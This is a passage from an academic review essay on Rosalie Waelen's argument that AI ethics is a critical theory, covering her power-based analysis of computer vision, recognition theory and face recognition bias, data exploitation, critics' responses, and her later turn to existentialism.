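- They lose epistemic agency, because they cannot tell what a system could infer from their image or what the law allows companies to do with it.
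- They lose testimonial agency when a system infers who they are or how they feel before they can say so themselves.
- They have fewer chances to act from moral duty if cameras catch every small offence and they obey only to avoid a fine.
- They lose skills, such as remembering faces, if they leave the task to a machine.

The first three overlap with privacy and transparency. Waelen writes in her conclusion that the analysis covers almost all of the eleven common principles in another "language", so the case for the new method depends on what it adds to them. Testimonial agency and the loss of skills are good candidates for such additions. The point about moral duty, which she takes from Hale (2005), is weaker. Someone who would never drop litter can still refrain for moral reasons when a camera is running. The argument applies better to people who are still forming their moral habits, such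 as children.

The other questions each produced findings too. An employer who used computer vision to check whether staff smile at customers or chat with each other would be exercising episodic power. Waelen objects that this keeps employees from doing their job well of their own accord. One of her findings about constitutive power is that people may change their behaviour because being watched makes them uncomfortable, even if nobody installed the camera to change it.

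A finding under systemic power illustrates the drawback of having a single standard. Storing and processing large amounts of visual data damages the environment. Waelen acknowledges that the central harm is environmental, but to fit it into the second step she argues that the industry's power violates the autonomy of activists, who have no chance of stopping the damage. That may be true, but it is an odd reason to worry about pollution, which would be just as bad if no activist had noticed it.

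Waelen also acknowledges that the framework gives little guidance on how severe an effect is. One camera that takes away a little anonymity may not matter much, but she argues that the loss becomes serious when it happens continuously. Whether the loss is serious in a given town depends on how many cameras there are and who can search the recordings, which takes fieldwork to find out.

### Cameras, recognition and exploitation

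In the three chapters after the trial, Waelen puts the four questions aside and works directly with ideas from critical theory. One chapter is a history of cameras, which offers some evidence for her claims about constitutive power. In the nineteenth century, for example, people being photographed said "prunes" to make their mouths look small, whereas people in Western countries now smile and say "cheese".

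The second study builds on Honneth's theory of recognition. Honneth holds that people develop self-confidence when others care about their needs, self-respect when others treat them as bearers of equal rights, and self-esteem when others value what they contribute. In *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology*, Waelen (2022) argues that face recognition systems can deny people recognition in three ways. The systems can misidentify members of some groups more often than members of others. They can get a person's traits wrong, as when software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. And a system that works as designed can still ignore how people see themselves, for instance if it has only two gender categories.

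Honneth was writing about relations between people, so it is not obvious that a machine can deny anyone recognition in his sense. Waelen replies pragmatically that, on one view of recognition, what matters is whether the experience harms a person's sense of self-worth as human disrespect does, which researchers would have to investigate empirically. She also doubts that the harm is severe enough to justify limits on the technology.

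In *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, Waelen and Wieczorek (2022) apply Honneth's theory to gender bias and give a simpler answer to the question about machines. They argue that AI systems mostly pass on a lack of recognition that already exists between people, through developers' prejudices or training data. Better data alone would therefore not be enough, and people would also have to change how they treat one another. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who found that three commercial systems for classifying gender from faces misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The further claim that such errors can damage women's self-worth rests on Honneth's theory rather than on these measurements.

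In the third study, chapter 8 of the dissertation, Waelen asks whether companies exploit people by turning their behaviour into data and selling predictions based on it. Marx held that employers exploit workers by keeping part of the value the workers produce. Christian Fuchs extends this to social media users, whom he regards as unpaid workers. Waelen disagrees, arguing that the data are only a by-product of people's lives and that the companies do the work of turning the data into predictions. She sees the exploitation in a double bind, in which people must give up either ownership of their data or much of modern social life. They can switch to more private services, but she considers the burden of doing so unjust.

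This depends on the claim that people have a moral right to their data because the data are a "manifestation" of the self. That claim is hard to reconcile with her reply to Fuchs. A footprint is also a by-product that reveals something about the person who left it, but few would say that the person owns it. The double bind might be easier to defend as a choice between being watched and being left out, without any claim about ownership.

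### Is power easier to work with than fairness?

Waelen admits that the framework, like the principles, may be of little help with systemic problems. Removing the bias from one hiring system does not remove the inequality that produced it. She answers that the wider tradition of critical theory can fill this gap, for example with ideas for democratising the AI industry. That is reasonable, but she claims the ability to address societal concerns as a main advantage over the principled approach, and this ability comes from the tradition, not from the four questions. Someone who works with principles can also draw on that tradition, including Honneth's work.

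In the closing chapter of *The Power of Computer Vision*, Waelen adds that the approach considers only effects on humans, and she leaves to future research the question of how critical theory could help change AI systems and the industry.

She still maintains that power is "more tangible" than ethical values and so arguably easier to study in practice. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, but Lukes said the same of power. Mittelstadt also gives fairness as an example of an ethical concept that researchers can quantify, though he warns that the result may be shallow. For instance, anyone with a set of labelled photographs can compare the error rates above across groups, even if people disagree about which comparison matters most.

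Researchers can sometimes measure episodic power too, using Dahl's formula. Suppose a shop shows personalised advertisements to a random half of its customers, and 3 in 100 of them buy a coat, compared with 1 in 100 of the others. The shop's power over this purchase is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. But researchers can't tell from this number whether the extra buyers acted against their own judgement or were glad to find the coat, which is the subject of Waelen's second step. Constitutive power is even harder to measure, because researchers would need to know what people would have been like if they had grown up without the technology.

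The case for analysing power is stronger when someone has to decide whether to use a system at all. A city council considering face recognition cameras learns something from equal error rates, but it also needs to know who may search the recordings, for what purpose, and how a person can challenge a false match. These concrete questions follow easily from Waelen's framework. The answers are harder to act on, because a developer can reduce error rates without help but needs the council, the police or a legislature to limit the searches.

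## 2022 to 2026: how others responded and where Waelen went next

Nobody appears to have published an article-length reply to Waelen's 2022 paper, and the existing discussions of it are short. A larger literature on AI ethics and power has developed alongside it. Two of the works closest to hers, both from 2022, do not cite her, so they are parallel arguments rather than responses.

### Wright and Ratti on the thesis

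Connor Wright (2022) summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI ethics. He accepts the thesis without objection and thinks that talking about power makes the aims of the principles easier to achieve. However, he restates the common goal as "emancipating humanity", whereas Waelen writes about individuals and groups within society. The difference matters because domination is usually a relation between people. If an employer uses software to track warehouse workers' every movement, the workers may need protection from the employer, but "humanity" includes both the workers and the employer.

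Wright thinks Ubuntu suits the thesis because both put humanity at the centre, but Waelen had mentioned it as a philosophy that might lead to less concern with individual emancipation. Wright's suggestion works only if a community can seek emancipation together. In her dissertation a year later, Waelen added the argument that it can.

Ratti discusses the paper while dividing AI ethics into three kinds. One case he uses, which helps to distinguish them, is a widely used algorithm in American healthcare that estimated patients' health risks from what they had spent on care. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, because spending is a good sign of illness only among people who can get care.

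- In "ethics and AI", the ethicist compares what a system does with commitments that society already has, such as equal treatment. This takes little technical knowledge.
- In "ethics in AI", the people who build systems turn such commitments into design choices, for instance by picking a better measure of illness.
- In "ethics of AI", the ethicist studies how a system and its setting shape each other. Here that would mean looking at how jobs, insurance and the distance to a clinic affected whose illness showed up in the data.

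Ratti puts Waelen's paper in the first kind, as an example that doesn't use principles. In his summary, AI may endanger emancipation and empowerment, so AI ethics *should* be framed in terms related to critical theory. A reader can accept this recommendation without believing that the field already is a critical theory. His classification fits the 2022 paper better than her later work. When she asks how a camera changes the habits of the people it films, she is studying a system in its setting, which belongs to the third kind.

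Ratti argues more broadly that many critics of AI ethics want one kind of it to do what another kind is meant to do. He replies to those who call the principles too abstract to apply that people weigh principles against each other rather than follow them as rules. Each community also has to turn them into standards, much as it does with the general provisions of a constitution. An engineer, for example, should not expect to learn from the principle of privacy how many days to keep a recording.

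If Ratti is right, Waelen loses one of her reasons for replacing the principles, since she repeats the complaint that they are too abstract. His reply can also be used to defend her own framework against the charge that it lacks detailed guidance. But it assumes that some community is able and willing to turn principles into standards. Ratti acknowledges that ethicists inside companies struggle to persuade colleagues to accept limits that would reduce profits, and he mentions Google's firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

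### Politics in place of ethics

Ratti's defence of principles rests partly on the Belmont Report of 1978, in which an American commission set out three principles for research on human subjects. On this account, the principles gave everyone something to agree on while they argued about applications. In a 2022 essay on politicising data ethics, Van Maanen draws the opposite lesson from the same commission, relying on the recollections of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who both worked on it. They reported that people of very different backgrounds usually agreed about what to do in a particular case, but began to disagree when they turned to the moral reasoning behind it. If that is typical, the common aim that Waelen finds beneath the principles may be less useful than she hopes, because people can cooperate well without one.

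Van Maanen proposes that ethicists start from questions, most of them adapted from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. The questions are who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when the right moment to act is, what makes the present arrangement seem legitimate, and with whom one should act. The first resembles Waelen's question about episodic power, but the last has no counterpart in her framework, which an analyst could work through alone.

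One of van Maanen's footnotes also bears on Waelen, although it is aimed at another scholar, who had made a collective form of freedom the overarching value of AI ethics. Van Maanen worries that a single value is open to the same objections as a list of values. That worry applies to emancipation, and even more to autonomy, the only standard in Waelen's 2023 framework. Van Maanen also wants to call the recommended work "politics", because companies would find that label harder to use in their public relations and because people who have never read Kant might feel freer to join in.

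A 2022 article in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to Waelen's vocabulary, calling for an "emancipatory framework" for research on AI ethics. It blames the lack of one largely on the technology industry, which funds researchers and leading conferences and keeps even researchers who take no money from it busy dealing with the problems it creates. The article's concern is with the questions researchers choose, not with their honesty. If most of the grants are for making a welfare algorithm fairer, for example, few people will study whether a welfare office should score families at all. The article recommends as a model the early Scandinavian projects in which system developers sided with workers and their unions to study how computers affected autonomy on the job. It answers the objection that this is activism, which might damage scholars' credibility, by arguing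 that the people a system affects have expertise of their own, so researchers can take sides without pretending to know everything.

Heilinger's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2022), published in the same journal a few months after Waelen's paper, proposes a milder reform. Heilinger includes structural background injustices among the issues that AI ethics neglects, but wants the field to learn more from philosophical ethics, whereas Waelen recommends critical theory. *Ethics as attention to context* addresses relations of power through the ethics of care, in which ethicists attend to particular situations and the inequalities in them. So one can take power seriously in AI ethics without the Frankfurt School, although Asaro, as noted earlier, doubts that an ethical perspective is well suited to examining power.

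Most of these writers urge AI ethics to take up power or emancipation, so they assume, contrary to Waelen's thesis, that these are not already its fundamental concern. The researcher Pratyusha Kalluri did the same two years before Waelen, in a *Nature* article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. In her title, Kalluri urges readers to ask how AI shifts power, not whether it is good or fair. On Waelen's reading of justice, anyone who asks whether a system is fair is already asking about power, so readers need not choose between the two questions. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* also treats emancipatory ethics as a separate framework, which an analyst can use alongside one based on consequences or duties. But it objects to oppressive structures because they inhibit people's own moral reflection, a reason close to Waelen's 2023 standard of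 autonomy.

Waelen could answer that the concern is there but implicit, and that these writers, like her, want to make it explicit. That answer would bring her close to them on what ethicists should do next, but it would not settle whether the field, as most people practise it, works for or against emancipation.

### Does AI ethics pursue emancipation or protect power?

Mühlhoff gives the most critical answer in the manifesto that closes his book *The Ethics of AI*. He extends his complaint about bug-fixing for the industry to academics who write guidelines, often on commission. He argues that they spare development teams from having to think about ethics and distract from the question of whether a political community wants the technology at all, given the interests behind it.

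His remedy has two steps, like Waelen's framework, but he wants ethicists to begin by examining themselves. They would first ask how their own idea of AI came about and who benefits from it, and only then judge technologies and proposals for regulating them. An ethicist who skipped the first step could carefully examine a chatbot for schools and never ask why the school thought it needed one. He adds that ethicists cannot leave this step to critical theorists, because its purpose is to change the ethicists. Waelen's definition of critical theory does not require this self-examination, so a field could meet her definition without doing what he asks.

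Others go further. In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, Tafani (2022) calls such narratives mystification and links them to companies' capture of culture and regulation. In *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind*, Prietl (2021) argues that current critiques of digitalisation also preserve power.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), a study of papers from two major conferences, provides some evidence of the field's practice, as opposed to its stated aims. Van Maanen reports that the study found a strong tendency towards abstract discussion that leaves out social structures and specific harms. It also sorts the field into computational, philosophical and critical work, which overlap. If critical work is one category among three, the label "critical theory" fits part of AI ethics much better than the whole. The study covers academic papers, while Waelen relied mainly on guidelines,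 but her thesis is about the entire field, so it has to hold for both.

The *Discover Artificial Intelligence* article adds a case from Denmark, where the finance minister set up a board to advise on responsible digitalisation of the public sector and appointed the general manager of Microsoft Denmark and Iceland to lead it. Waelen's list of principles could not show what is wrong with this appointment, because the board might endorse transparency, fairness and autonomy, all of which she counts as emancipatory, while a company with an interest in selling software to the state helps to decide what those principles require.

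The healthcare algorithm is harder to classify. A better measure of illness might get sick people treatment they would otherwise have missed, which is empowerment by any definition. But the correction would also make the product more attractive to hospitals and leave in place the conditions that kept some patients away from doctors. Mühlhoff accurately describes such repairs as a service to industry, but omits the benefit to patients. *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence* is more convincing. It recommends a continuum of action, from criticism that aims to transform the structures behind AI to smaller strategic improvements. It also warns that critics often work inside the systems of power they challenge, which is true of many academic ethicists as well as those employed by companies.

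Much of the disagreement between Waelen and the critics arises because her evidence concerns the purpose of the principles, while theirs concerns what people do with them. Both could be right, since guideline writers may sincerely want to protect people from domination and still produce texts that help a company avoid regulation. But a critical theorist has reason to give more weight to the effects and to consider an emancipatory aim insufficient. According to *Critical bioethics*, which proposes critical theory as a new paradigm for bioethics, the Frankfurt School's position implies that research which ignores asymmetries of power affirms the resulting injustices.

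The critics could still use her reading of the principles as a starting point for an immanent critique of the companies that publish them. But the label "critical theory" carries a risk, because a company that publishes guidelines to calm its critics would presumably welcome being credited with contributing to one.

### From critical theory to existentialism

Waelen continued to work on critical theory after her dissertation, and in April 2025 she gave a work-in-progress talk in Sydney on critical theory and the philosophy and ethics of AI. The abstract, circulated by Deranty (2025) in *WIP presentation Rosalie Waelen 22 April*, opens with the first generation of the Frankfurt School, whose accounts of technology she had set aside in 2022. It mentions their interest in technology, their questions about progress, and Walter Benjamin's worries about what the camera was doing to the arts. This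 suggests that she had come to find them more relevant, though it does not show that she accepts their conclusions.

In the same year she reviewed the sociologist Simon Lindgren's *Critical Theory of AI* for the journal *AI & Society*. According to the publisher's description, social analysis of AI may be reduced to "ethics", "responsibility" and "fairness", and these issues need a more thorough treatment in terms of power and contention. Lindgren thus offers critical theory as a remedy for the narrowness of AI ethics, whereas the title of Waelen's 2022 paper calls AI ethics a critical theory.

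In *Existentialists wanted*, Waelen (2026) moves away from that dispute and argues that the philosophy of AI centres too much on ethics. In her view, the wider research community considers philosophers' work on AI relevant only if it ultimately addresses ethical and societal implications. Philosophers therefore often write recommendations for policymakers and developers, but few advise ordinary users on how to live. Yet AI is changing how people relate to their loved ones, their jobs and their own abilities, and this changes the experience of being human. She calls for an existentialist philosophy of AI to help users make sense of these changes.

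Suppose a translator now spends her days correcting machine translations. An analyst using Waelen's earlier framework would ask who decided this, how it affects her skills, and whether she has any say in it. The answers could support a union's demands or a new law. But the translator could not learn from them whether to stay in the profession, or how to think about an ability that took her twenty years to acquire.

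The essay mostly sets the 2022 thesis aside rather than revising it, since the case for existentialism does not depend on whether AI ethics is a critical theory. Waelen's earlier framework already covered changes in people's identity and abilities, but it counted them as problems only if they limited autonomy. In 2026 she says these changes matter beyond their ethical and societal importance. In 2022 she also recommended the language of power partly because developers and policymakers could use it, but she now regards the habit of writing for them as a limitation.

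*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalised AI advisers, argues that personalisation can turn structural injustices into challenges for each person to overcome alone. Critics of AI ethics would recognise this danger, and a philosopher who merely helped the translator come to terms with lower pay would deserve the same criticism. Critical and humanist perspectives are compatible, though, and *Us and artificial intelligence* calls for both. The translator could use both by finding out who keeps the money that the machine saves before she decides what her work still means to her.
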